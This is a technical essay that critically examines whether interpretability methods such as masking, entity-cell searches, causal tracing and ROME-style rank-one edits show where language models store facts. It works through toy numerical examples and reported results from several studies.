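Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models keep task-specific encodings of individual facts "instead of drawing from a shared, task-invariant store". But their search rewards masks for being separate, and such masks can exist even when every neuron serves both formats. Suppose four neurons contribute to the score of the right answer as follows:

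| Neuron | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +2 |
| B | +1 | −2 |
| C | +2 | +3 |
| D | −2 | +1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

Removing A and B takes the open-question score from 4 to 0 and leaves the multiple-choice score at 4, because their effects on the multiple-choice score cancel out. Removing C and D does the opposite. A and B alone also give the full open-question score. The two pairs share no neurons, and each is necessary, sufficient and specific for one format, yet every neuron in the table affects both scores. Real models are not simple sums, but their hundreds of thousands of neurons give a search many more combinations to choose from.

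Elhelo and colleagues consider the objection that their search might find such sets in any large network. They reply that they measured the results on wordings and facts that the search did not use. This is good evidence that the masks did not merely fit the training prompts, but it doesn't answer the objection. Neurons A and B would pass the same test if their contributions stayed similar across wordings.

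They also argue that the results rule out a shared store with a separate readout for each format. Removing the store should damage the fact in every format, and removing a readout should damage every fact in that format, but removing what their masks selected did neither. However, the specificity goal penalizes a mask for selecting anything whose removal has either effect. If a shared store exists, the penalty pushes the search away from it and toward whatever else affects only the target. The masks therefore show that parts of the computation can be isolated for one fact in one format, but not whether those parts draw on something shared. Where zeroing the selected parts removed only 29% of the accuracy, most of the model's ability to answer survived elsewhere.

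In the main experiment, the researchers trained the masks for each fact one after another and excluded any component that an earlier mask had selected. They then repeated the experiment without this rule, and the masks still hardly overlapped. On average, 5% of the neurons that appeared in either of two masks appeared in both, compared with 0.4% for random sets of neurons from the same layers. For attention heads, the overlap between masks was 0.6%.

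So the exclusion rule did not cause the separation. But the specificity goal was still in place, and it discourages overlap by itself. The experiment also did not compare two searches for the same fact in the same format. If the masks from those searches also shared only 5% of their neurons, the small overlap between formats would not be evidence that the format makes a difference.

Two such masks could differ if a model encodes the same fact in several places. Elhelo and colleagues adapted their masking method from *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues, 2023), which they cite as suggesting that different sets of parameters can encode the same knowledge. They do not establish how many sets encode a fact within one format, but they suggest investigating this by repeating the search while excluding the components already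 found.

Elhelo and colleagues also tested the masks in a setting the masks were not trained for. They asked Gemma-2-9B which country various landmarks are in, and let it reason before answering. Zeroing the components for the question's format reduced accuracy by 12% to 30%, compared with 20% to 72% when the model answered directly. Zeroing the most damaging set from another format reduced it by 11% to 31%, compared with at most 8% for direct answers. The researchers infer that reasoning draws on the components of several formats. That may be right, but the result also means that the masks were much less specific when the model reasoned first, which the specificity goal had not covered.

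### Entity cells

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (April 2026), Yona, Barzilay and colleagues looked instead for a single neuron that identifies the subject of a fact. They call such neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" that neuroscientists once imagined would respond only to one's grandmother. They recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the subject's name in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each of 200 well-known people, places and other subjects, they chose the neuron whose response was strongest and most consistent across prompts.

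In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of these neurons were in the first six. The one for Barack Obama is neuron 10,941 in layer 2. When Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. By their criteria, 131 of the 200 neurons had a clear effect on their own subject without disrupting the model.

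For these 131, they also tried to get the model to produce facts without the subject's name. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the activations at "X" to an average over many subjects, and switched on one subject's cell. A right answer appeared in the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of 109 questions that it could answer with the name present. With another subject's cell, the figure was 1.8%.

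These are large effects for one neuron out of hundreds of thousands, and the neuron for a subject often stays the same when the spelling or language changes. The neuron for Paris, for example, was the same in several scripts. But the tests favored large effects in some ways. Multiplying by −3 removes a neuron's contribution and also pushes the model in the opposite direction, so it is not a clean test of whether the neuron is necessary. In the second experiment, the researchers tried nine strengths for each subject, the highest 200 times the lowest, and chose the best.

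Some cells may also respond to part of a name. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same cell, as do Troy and Helen of Troy.

The results were weaker in most other models. Restoring facts by switching on cells worked for 75 of the 131 subjects in Qwen2.5-7B and 23 of 37 in OLMo-7B, but for only 5 of 40 in each of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Even in OLMo-7B, suppressing a cell also affected the comparison subject.

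An entity cell works more like an address that later layers use to look up facts about the entity, and isn't a store for a particular fact. The Obama cell, for example, helps the model retrieve Obama's spouse, birthplace and party. Yona and colleagues describe the cells as access points to facts that may be spread more widely.

This makes the two 2026 studies easier to reconcile. If a model has a neuron that identifies France, removing it should damage facts about France in every question format. The masks of Elhelo and colleagues had to avoid such damage, so they would tend to leave that neuron out even if it was essential. A model could have both this shared neuron and later components that matter more for one format than another. The studies used different models, and no one has yet shown both in the same one.

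### Superposition and the choice of unit

All these searches require a choice of what to count as a part. Most use neurons, which are easy to identify and switch off, but a model doesn't have to use one neuron for one piece of information. It can represent a feature as a direction, which is a pattern of activation across many neurons.

Suppose two neurons represent two features, "in Seattle" as the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "is a tower" as (0.8, −0.6). If only the Seattle feature is present, with strength 5, the neurons have activations of 3 and 4. A later layer can recover that strength by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the Seattle direction and adding the results, which gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The same calculation for the tower feature gives 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0.

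Zeroing the first neuron lowers the Seattle reading to 3.2 and changes the tower reading from 0 to −2.4. Someone testing neurons would conclude that the Seattle feature is spread over both neurons and that neither neuron is specific to it. But if the axes run along the two feature directions instead, each feature is a single number, and removing one doesn't change the other.

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is present, with strength 1, the other two read −0.5, and a nonlinear function that turns negative numbers into zero removes this error. When two are present at that strength, each reads only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when few features occur at once, which suits facts because any one prompt involves only a tiny fraction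 of what a model knows. Thousands of neurons have room for a very large number of directions that barely interfere with one another.

A fact could therefore involve 1,500 neurons and still be compact in other coordinates. Superposition would also explain why removing neurons so often harms related information. Bayazit and colleagues chose to test individual weights as well as neurons for this reason, since one neuron can serve several purposes. In GPT-2 small, they looked for parts whose removal would suppress a group of related triples from WordNet, a database of word meanings:

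| What the mask could remove | Share removed | Rise in perplexity on target triples | Change on other triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual weights | 1.4% | 590.9 | −0.2 |
| Whole neurons | 4.7% | 715.9 | +22.2 |

Both masks suppressed the target, but the mask that could select individual weights removed less of the network and did almost no harm to other triples. How specific a set of parts looks therefore depends on the unit the mask selects, even for the same knowledge in the same model.

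Switching on the Obama entity cell adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Other neurons could in principle combine to add the same vector, so the experiment mainly shows that this direction leads the model to produce facts about Obama, and only secondarily that one neuron supplies it.

Being free to choose any direction makes it too easy to find a compact location for a fact. The difference between a model's activations for "The Space Needle" and "The Eiffel Tower" is always a single direction, whether or not the model uses it. Before a direction counts as the location of a fact, intervening on it should at least change the model's answers about that fact on new prompts without changing its answers about other facts. Even then, an intervention can succeed through a direction that the model does not normally use.

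## What "site" means, and what a successful edit shows

"Site" only names a place, so it sounds more cautious than "store". Researchers identify sites in three different ways, which may not pick out the same place.

- A *readout site* is a place where a probe or the logit lens can find the information.
- A *restoration site* is a place where restoring clean activations brings back a lost answer, as in causal tracing. The "early site" and "late site" of Meng and colleagues are restoration sites.
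- An *edit site* is the layer or weight matrix that an editing method changes.

A readout or restoration site is a layer and a token position, while an edit site is only a layer, so "ROME edits the early site" can't be literally true. ROME uses activations at the subject's last token to identify the subject, but the model uses the edited matrix at every token of every prompt.

Claims that a fact is stored at a particular layer often rest on the success of an edit at that layer. How well a successful edit supports such a claim depends on what the edit does.

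### How ROME computes an edit

ROME changes the second matrix, W, of one MLP layer. This matrix turns neuron activations into the layer's output. Meng and colleagues treat the whole pattern of neuron activations as a key, k, and the output Wk as its value, whereas in Geva and colleagues' earlier account, each neuron has its own key and value.

Suppose we want GPT-2 XL to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first computes a key, k*, for the subject. It runs the model on texts that end with "The Space Needle", each starting with a different short random passage, and averages the neuron activations at the last token.

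It then searches for a value, v*, by replacing the layer's output at that token with a trial vector and adjusting the vector until the model completes the prompt with "Paris". The search also penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the landmark as the same kind of thing.

The last step is to find a change Δ to the matrix that makes (W + Δ)k* = v* while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. The disturbance for a key k is Δk, so ROME minimizes the sum of |Δk|² over a large sample of keys. Let C be the sum of kkᵀ over that sample, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. Each row δ of Δ then has to minimize δᵀCδ while δ · k* equals the matching entry of the gap v* − Wk*. Call that entry g. The standard method for such problems, Lagrange multipliers, takes the expression

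½ δᵀCδ − λ(δ · k* − g)

and sets its derivative with respect to δ to zero. This gives Cδ = λk*, or δ = λC⁻¹k*. Every row is therefore a multiple of the same vector, C⁻¹k*, which is what "rank-one" means in the method's name. Choosing each λ to close the gap gives the update:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Multiplying W′ by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which is v*, as required. For any other key k, the output shifts by the gap times

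s = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The factor s is 1 for k* itself and 0 for a key that has nothing in common with it in this sense.

### A two-by-two example

Take a layer with two neurons and two outputs. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so W returns every key unchanged. The subject's key is k* = (1, 0), and the desired value is v* = (0, 1). Before the edit, the layer outputs (1, 0) for the subject. Suppose later layers turn (1, 0) into "Seattle" and (0, 1) into "Paris".

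The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Because C is the identity, C⁻¹k* is just (1, 0) and the denominator is 1. With matrices written row by row and the rows separated by semicolons, the update is

W′ = [1, 0; 0, 1] + [−1, 0; 1, 0] = [0, 0; 1, 1]

The new matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the edit succeeds. It still sends (0, 1) to (0, 1), so a subject with that key keeps its old answer. A key that partly overlaps with k*, such as (0.6, 0.8), gets 0.6 of the change, so its output moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4).

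We can repeat the edit on a matrix of zeros, which stores nothing. The gap is (0, 1), and the new matrix is [0, 0; 1, 0]. It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves the output for (0, 1) at (0, 0). By both tests, this edit is as successful as the first.

The update can be computed even if W held no earlier trace of the fact. It depends on the old matrix only through Wk*, the matrix's current output for the subject, and the formula subtracts that output whether it encodes "Seattle" or nothing relevant. The search for v* doesn't use that output, because it replaces the layer's output at that token.

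Meng and colleagues assume that W already works as a memory, the best fit to some set of keys and values. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda, derives the same update without that assumption, as the rank-one change that produces v* from k* and otherwise alters the layer's output least.

For an edit to succeed in a real model, the activations at that layer must also distinguish the Space Needle from other subjects, and later layers must be able to turn some output at that token into "Paris". A successful edit is good evidence that both conditions hold, but both can hold even if the layer didn't supply "Seattle" before the edit.

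### The argument from editing to storage

Meng and colleagues used ROME to test their tracing results in the weights. In one example, they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL. When they gave the edited model a different sentence about Curie, it credited him with inventing the first vaccine. It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy, an error it had made before the edit too. Written out in full, the argument from such results to storage has four premises:

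1. After an edit at layer L, the model gives the new answer in various wordings and still gives its old answers about other subjects.
2. The edit worked by replacing something that the model was already using at layer L.
3. What the edit replaced was the original fact.
4. An equally good edit elsewhere would have failed.

If all four hold, the fact was at layer L and nowhere else. But the Curie example directly supports only the first. An edit at layer L could change the model's answer even if the original fact was elsewhere, just as a correction slip glued into the back of a book can change what readers believe wherever the book made the original claim.

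Meng and colleagues have some evidence for the fourth premise, because they compared edits at different layers and tokens. But they hypothesize that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact, and that hypothesis doesn't require editing to work at only one layer.

### Interventions at random places

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit at a carefully chosen place is stronger evidence of localization than a successful edit at a random one. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers, using TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. They trained a probe on every head to tell true answers from false ones, then chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. These heads are readout sites for truthfulness.

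They began with an existing steering method. At each chosen head, it adds a vector based on the average difference between the activations for true and false answers. They scored the model's answers by multiplying a truthfulness rating by an informativeness rating. Steering the chosen heads worked much better than steering random heads, which they tested with 16 sets of 16 heads. Steering the random sets often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

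The comparison favors the chosen heads, so it is weaker evidence that truthfulness is localized in them than it appears. If a probe can't separate true from false answers at a head, the average difference there may be mostly noise. The random heads may have failed because the intervention on them was poor.

Wang and Veitch therefore optimized the intervention at each set of heads to make true answers more probable relative to false ones. The optimized intervention worked about as well at the chosen heads as training all the heads together, and it was often just as effective at the random heads, which had done so badly before. They then tried 24 randomly selected heads one at a time. Five matched the result of training all the heads, and none of those five had a highly accurate probe.

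The probed heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so they may be specially connected to how the model ranks answers rather than to what it writes. Wang and Veitch don't regard this as rigorous evidence of localization either.

All of this concerns steering activations toward truthful answers in general, and none of it rewrites a stored fact. Many places in a model might be able to make its answers more truthful. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris has to affect one landmark and leave the others alone, so it may have fewer places to choose from. The optimized interventions are also less local than they sound. With o for the outputs of all the heads in a layer, each intervention adds

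(a · o) × Σ W_h b_h

to the residual stream, where W_h is the output matrix of head h. Training sets the vectors a and b_h. Wang and Veitch allow b_h to be nonzero only for the selected heads, which restricts where the added vector comes from. But they describe no such restriction on a, so the strength of an intervention "at one head" can depend on all 32 heads in its layer.

The experiment still shows why a successful edit needs to be compared with edits at other places. Wang and Veitch point out that if "localized" means only that an edit at this place can change the behaviour, a successful edit trivially supports localization. At the other extreme, the word could mean that the place is unique, or at least necessary. They see no useful meaning that would let a location count even if it were no better than a randomly chosen one. A fair comparison also needs the best available edit at each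 place, since a standard method may suit some places better than others.

### A patch that works through an inactive path

An intervention can also succeed without replacing anything the model was using. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows this with a network that copies its input. For an input x, the network computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, which equals x.

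The third number carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but does not affect the output, so the paper calls it causally disconnected. The paper calls the second dormant because it is always 0, although any other value would change the output.

Run the network on 3 and then on 7. The hidden numbers are (3, 0, 3) and (7, 0, 7). Now patch from the second run into the first:

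| What the patch copies | Hidden numbers after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The first number | (7, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The second number | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The third number | (3, 0, 7) | 7 |
| The direction that mixes the first and second equally | (5, 2, 3) | 7 |

In the last row, the patch is along the direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). It measures how far each run's hidden numbers extend in that direction, then adds the difference to the run it is changing. The two distances are 7/√2 and 3/√2, so the difference is 4/√2. Multiplying this by v gives (2, 2, 0), and adding that to (3, 0, 3) gives (5, 2, 3). The output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7.

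The patch makes the network behave as if its input were 7, although the number that normally carries the input stays at 3. The mixed direction picks up the difference between the runs from the first number and passes it to the output through the second. This path is never active in normal use, because the second number is never 2. Someone who saw only the change from 3 to 7 might conclude that the network represents its input in the mixed direction.

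MLP layers have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, the second MLP matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, or three quarters, have no effect on the output. Activations can still differ between two prompts along these disconnected dimensions, and a patch can combine such a difference with a direction that does affect the output.

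### From patches to facts and rank-one edits

The same paper looked for this effect in factual recall, using 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly. The two facts in each pair share a relation. For example, a pair could be the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, the paper used distributed alignment search to find one direction in an MLP layer's activations. Patching along that direction at the subject's last token was meant to replace the first answer with the second, such as "Paris" with "Rome".

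The patches very often succeeded, but their effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores. Replacing the layer's entire activation also had a negligible effect, even though this transfers everything the layer computed about the other subject.

This last result shows that a patch along one direction can have a much larger effect than the layer's normal activity. It doesn't prove that the layer contributes nothing to recall, and neither do the negligible effects of single MLP layers in causal tracing.

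The researchers also ran a test on GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. In a side computation, they replaced an MLP layer's weights with random ones, then added only the effect of the patch to the real model. They still found a direction that changed the model's preference between the names, and its effect was stronger than in the trained layer. Because the weights were random, that direction can't reflect anything the layer learned. The researchers conclude that the existence of such a direction depends more on the layer's position in the network than on the information the layer contains.

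Patches and ROME edits are closely related. A patch along a direction v adds a multiple of the fixed vector Wv to the layer's output, and a ROME edit, which is a rank-one change to the weights, also adds a multiple of one fixed vector. The researchers proved that for every patch of this kind, some rank-one edit makes the same change to the layer's output at that token. Because the edit is permanent and also affects other tokens, they compared the model's predictions under the patch and under the edit, and found negligible differences.

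The reverse is only approximately true. A patch uses a direction of length 1, which limits the size of its effect, so it can't generally reproduce a ROME edit. The researchers therefore used a looser intervention, which replaces an activation x with

x − (v · x)v

for a vector v of any length. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, this came close to the ROME edits on all their measures. When they removed the part of v that the output matrix ignores, the intervention achieved less than 0.1% of the possible rise in the new answer's probability. In those layers, something very similar to a ROME edit thus works almost entirely by way of activity that normally has no effect.

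The paper offers this to explain Hase and colleagues' finding that ROME can work in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored. This is plausible, but layers 20 to 35 are mostly above the early site, where the MLP effect peaked around layer 17, so the close match doesn't show whether an edit at layer 17 replaces a stored fact. The comparison also covered only the new answer's probability and the total disturbance to the layer's output, and left out related facts that should also change.

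These findings don't make ROME a bad editor, because an editing method is supposed to alter the model and can legitimately use an inactive path to do so. The researchers say the illusion lies in assuming that a successful edit shows where the fact was stored.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the next matrix's output, so a genuine representation will usually extend into those directions too. If so, removing the part in those directions would normally weaken the effect, even when the representation is genuine.

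They support this with the copying network. Its third hidden number, the direction (0, 0, 1), carries the input to the output if any direction does. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so this direction splits into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that doesn't, (0, −0.4, 0.8). With inputs 3 and 7, patching along the whole direction gives 7. By their formula, patching along only the part that affects the output gives 3.8, so 80% of the effect is lost and the test would reject the correct direction.

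But this loss disappears if the vector is rescaled to length 1, as the definition of a patch in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* requires. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) then becomes about (0, 0.89, 0.45), and the patch gives 7. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but by this calculation it removes the loss.

The rescaled test doesn't help in this network either, because the suspicious mixed direction also passes it. The network outputs one number, so only one direction in its hidden layer affects the output. Both candidates reduce to that direction once we remove the part that doesn't affect the output. The toy example shows how a patch can use an inactive path, but not whether the test can detect one.

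The test distinguishes between directions in a real model. In the John and Mary task, patching along a direction in an MLP layer reduced GPT-2 small's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% without the ignored part. Patching along a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% without the ignored part, which in this case was whatever the heads that copy the name don't read. A reduction of more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

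Wu and colleagues have a different objection to the MLP result. The patch changed the model's actual prediction only 4.2% of the time, and they regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. The original paper had already argued that a partial shift from one component can still matter, because circuits often spread a signal over several components. Both groups found much stronger effects in the residual stream than in the MLP layer.

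Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the factual-recall experiment. The researchers who ran it fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce the other fact's answer, and Wu and colleagues suspect many directions could do that. They would want to train a direction on many facts and test it on new ones before treating it as an explanation of how the model works.

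That is a good reason not to interpret these directions as the model's own representation of location. It does much less to defend inferring storage from a successful edit, because ROME also fits its value v* to a single new fact. If many directions can produce one chosen answer, a successful edit is weak evidence about what the layer held before.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda raise a deeper difficulty themselves, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Whether a path counts as inactive can depend on the choice of coordinates. Describe the same copying network with three new perpendicular axes:

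- d₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2
- d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6
- d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

For an input of 3, the coordinates are about 2.12, −3.67 and 0. The output weights for the new axes are √2, 0 and √3, so the output is √2 × 2.12 = 3, as before. Now d₁, the mixed direction that looked suspicious, carries the input to the output. The second axis is disconnected and the third is dormant. The network's behaviour hasn't changed, so behaviour alone can't show which description is right.

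The researchers reply that real models have meaningful boundaries between components. To make a suspicious MLP direction look natural in the same way, someone would have to mix the activations of the MLP layer with those of other components, such as the residual stream. The researchers consider such a mixture a worse explanation because attention heads and MLP layers seem to do different kinds of work. They also think it unlikely that every MLP layer between two communicating components contains strong signals that happen to cancel out. These arguments are reasonable, but they rest on simplicity and plausibility, and the researchers admit that they have no agreed definition of a correct explanation to check against.

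### Edits that don't carry over

The argument from editing also assumes that the edit changed a fact, but the edit may only have changed which words tend to follow others. Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The edited model made the same mistake after "The authors near the dancers", but still used plural verbs after "The pilots". It would be strange to conclude from these results that the edited layer had stored a fact about authors, even though the edit carried over to a similar sentence and didn't affect a different subject.

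They then tested two consequences that a changed fact should have. The first is symmetry, which means that if Rome is now the capital of Canada, Canada should be the country whose capital is Rome. After they edited GPT-2 XL to change Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But it continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada's federalist system of government", and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

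Across larger sets of facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to the original prompt 96% to 100% of the time after ROME edits, and LLaMA-2 7B gave it every time. Both models succeeded much less often on the reversed prompts.

Symmetry is a demanding test, though. Rome is the capital of Italy, so "Italy" remains a sensible answer. Unedited models can also often state a fact in only one direction (the reversal curse). Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME edits work in one direction and that changing both directions takes two edits. An edit that perfectly replaced a one-way association would still fail this test, so failing it is weak evidence about whether anything was stored at the edit site. The failure does show that the edit changed less than the triple (Canada, has capital, Ottawa) suggests.

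The second test is synonymy. Niu and colleagues edited people's fields of work in the model and then asked for their occupations. If Anaxagoras now works in linguistics instead of philosophy, the model should also call him a linguist. Success was again much lower than on the original prompts. The subject is the same in both prompts, so a change of key is an unlikely explanation. The value is a more likely cause, because the search for v* favors vectors that make the model produce "linguistics" after a particular prompt, and doesn't require the model to infer that Anaxagoras is a linguist.

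Related tests by other researchers support the same conclusion. Niu and colleagues cite an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard. The edited model should then say that he studied in Boston, not Dublin. Editing methods passed about 50% of such tests, compared with about 90% of tests that only reworded the edited fact.

An edit can also fail to carry over to synonyms for the subject. Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL so that it completed "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer" instead of "dentist". When they replaced "toothache" with "tooth pain" or "odontalgia", the edited model still produced "dentist".

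ROME's formula suggests why. Different words can produce different keys, and the update is designed to keep the values of other keys unchanged. In the two-by-two example, the key (0, 1) kept its old value. That is the desired result if (0, 1) represents another subject, but not if it represents another name for the same subject. The formula does not distinguish between these cases.

The original model recommended a dentist for all three words. It may have learned a separate association for each, and the edit could have replaced one of them. Or it may have relied on something common to all three, which the edit bypassed for "toothache" and left in place. The edit's success on the original prompt doesn't show which of these happened.

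## Whether causal tracing predicts where edits succeed

A successful edit at a layer is weak evidence that the layer held the original fact. Researchers have often reasoned in the other direction, tracing facts first and then editing where the traces are strongest. For example, ROME's default layer in GPT-J, layer 6, comes from averaged traces. Hase and colleagues tested individual facts and found that the places where traces are strongest are not reliably the best places to edit, although one would expect them to be if tracing finds where a model stores a fact.

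### Two averages that agree

Meng and colleagues had already compared tracing with editing. They ran ROME on GPT-2 XL many times, varying both the layer it edited and the token from which it computed its key, and reported "strong correlations" with their tracing results. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and they carried over best to reworded prompts at layer 18, close to layer 17, where the tracing effect of the MLP layers peaked.

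Both sets of results are averages over many facts, so they can agree even when the trace and edit results differ for individual facts. Suppose one fact has its strongest trace at layer 5 and is easiest to edit at layer 15, while another has its strongest trace at layer 15 and is easiest to edit at layer 5. The average trace and average edit score would both peak at layers 5 and 15, although the trace points to the wrong layer for each fact. Anyone who wants to use a trace to choose where to edit a particular fact needs to compare the trace and edit results for that fact.

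### Three scores for an edit

Hase and colleagues took their facts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built for testing edits. Each entry has a prompt, a true answer, a false answer for the edit to insert, paraphrases of the prompt, and prompts about similar subjects. Hase and colleagues kept the 652 facts whose prompts GPT-J completed correctly, which were 32.6% of those sampled.

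Let p be the probability of the new, false answer before the edit and p′ its probability afterwards. The rewrite score is the rise in probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (p′ − p) / (1 − p)

If an edit raises the model's probability of "Paris" as the Space Needle's location from 0.02 to 0.95, the score is 0.93 / 0.98, or about 0.95. The paraphrase score is the average of the same formula over reworded prompts that keep the subject's name.

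The neighborhood score measures damage to other facts. It uses a prompt about a different subject with the same true answer, such as another Seattle landmark:

neighborhood score = 1 − |p′ − p| / (0.5 + |p − 0.5|)

The denominator is the largest possible change from p. If the edit also raises the probability of "Paris" for the other landmark from 0.01 to 0.21, the score is 1 − 0.20 / 0.99, or about 0.80. A score of 1 means the edit had no effect on the neighbor.

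### The comparison fact by fact

For each fact, the researchers edited GPT-J with ROME at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, one layer at a time. They then compared each rewrite score with the fractional tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer. To measure the tracing effect, they restored five MLP layers at once and took the largest effect at any token.

Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there (a correlation of −0.13), though they should have been easier if tracing were a good guide. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The minus sign at layer 6 probably doesn't mean much, because the correlation there was −0.006 when Hase and colleagues used unscaled measures like those of the original ROME study, with the tracing effect at the subject's last token.

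They also fitted regressions that predict the rewrite score across all the edits. R² is the share of the variance in the scores that a regression explains.

| What the regression uses | R² |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the regression includes the layer, tracing adds 0.1 percentage points.

The result held under many variations, including a window of ten layers, a second dataset and GPT-2 XL. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where one would most expect the trace to help. For those facts, the layer alone explained 92.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 92.9%.

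The most important variation tests whether a place is necessary for producing an answer. Tracing tests whether the place is sufficient to bring the answer back, but an edit's success might depend on necessity instead. The researchers set the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero, five layers at a time, and measured how much the answer's probability fell. The size of the drop didn't predict edit success either.

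### Making the edit more like the trace

Editing and tracing differ in obvious ways. An edit works on a clean prompt and promotes a false answer, while tracing works on a noisy prompt and brings back the true one. Hase and colleagues therefore defined five editing problems, some of them closer to tracing than others. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", they are:

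- Error Injection, the usual problem, makes the model answer "Sweden".
- Tracing Reversal makes the model give whatever answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
- Fact Erasure makes "Spain" less probable.
- Fact Amplification makes "Spain" more probable than it already is.
- Fact Forcing adds noise to the subject, as in tracing, and makes the model answer "Spain" anyway.

They tried each problem with four methods. ROME changes one layer. MEMIT, its successor, can insert many facts at once and here spreads one edit over five layers. The other two methods are constrained fine-tuning of one layer and of five adjacent layers. Constrained fine-tuning is ordinary training with a limit on how far each weight can move. The five-layer methods can change exactly the layers that the trace restored.

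The first number in each table cell is the percentage of variance in the rewrite score that the layer explains. The second is how many percentage points tracing adds.

| Editing problem | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 75.6 + 0.2 | 77.5 + 0.2 | 94.7 + 0.1 | 67.7 + 0.1 |
| Tracing Reversal | 6.7 + 0.0 | 75.1 + 0.1 | 29.4 + 1.5 | 21.2 + 0.6 |
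| Fact Erasure | 64.3 + 0.3 | 69.8 + 0.2 | 85.7 + 0.0 | 92.5 + 0.0 |
| Fact Amplification | 38.3 + 1.0 | 42.4 + 1.1 | 88.0 + 0.0 | 90.5 + 0.1 |
| Fact Forcing | 69.7 + 2.7 | 63.4 + 3.2 | 42.2 + 0.3 | 34.5 + 0.9 |

Tracing never adds more than 3.2 points. The Fact Erasure results are perhaps the most surprising, since knowing where a fact is should help most when the aim is to remove it.

In Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, the closest case to a positive result, larger tracing effects go with better edits at many layers. The researchers attribute this to the noisy prompt, by elimination. The choice of answer doesn't seem to matter, because Error Injection, Tracing Reversal and Fact Amplification promote different answers with similar results. Nor does it seem to matter whether the edit raises or lowers a probability, because Fact Erasure and Fact Amplification also give similar results. Noise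 plausibly helps because the edit then has to supply the same missing information that a restoration supplies. But it can't be the whole explanation, because tracing added only 0.3 points for ROME and 0.9 for MEMIT on the same noisy prompts.

### How much the last layer matters

The 94.7% figure suggests that the choice of layer is crucial for ROME, but in the same paper ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, layer 28. Without layer 28, there is almost no variation between layers for any predictor to explain.

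Figures in the paper's appendix imply that nearly all of the layer effect comes from layer 28. The regression that uses only the layer has a root mean squared error (roughly the size of a typical prediction error) of 0.073. The total variance of the scores is therefore about 0.073² / (1 − 0.947), or 0.10, and differences between layers account for about 0.095 of it. The averages at layers other than 28 all lie between 0.96 and 1, so differences among them can contribute at most 0.0004 of that 0.095.

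If one layer out of *n* has an average score lower than the others by a gap *d*, it produces a variance of

d² × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)

For this to equal 0.095, *d* must be about 0.93 if the regression covers eight layers, or 0.98 if it covers nine. The rewrite scores at the other layers average about 0.98, so the average at layer 28 must be close to zero.

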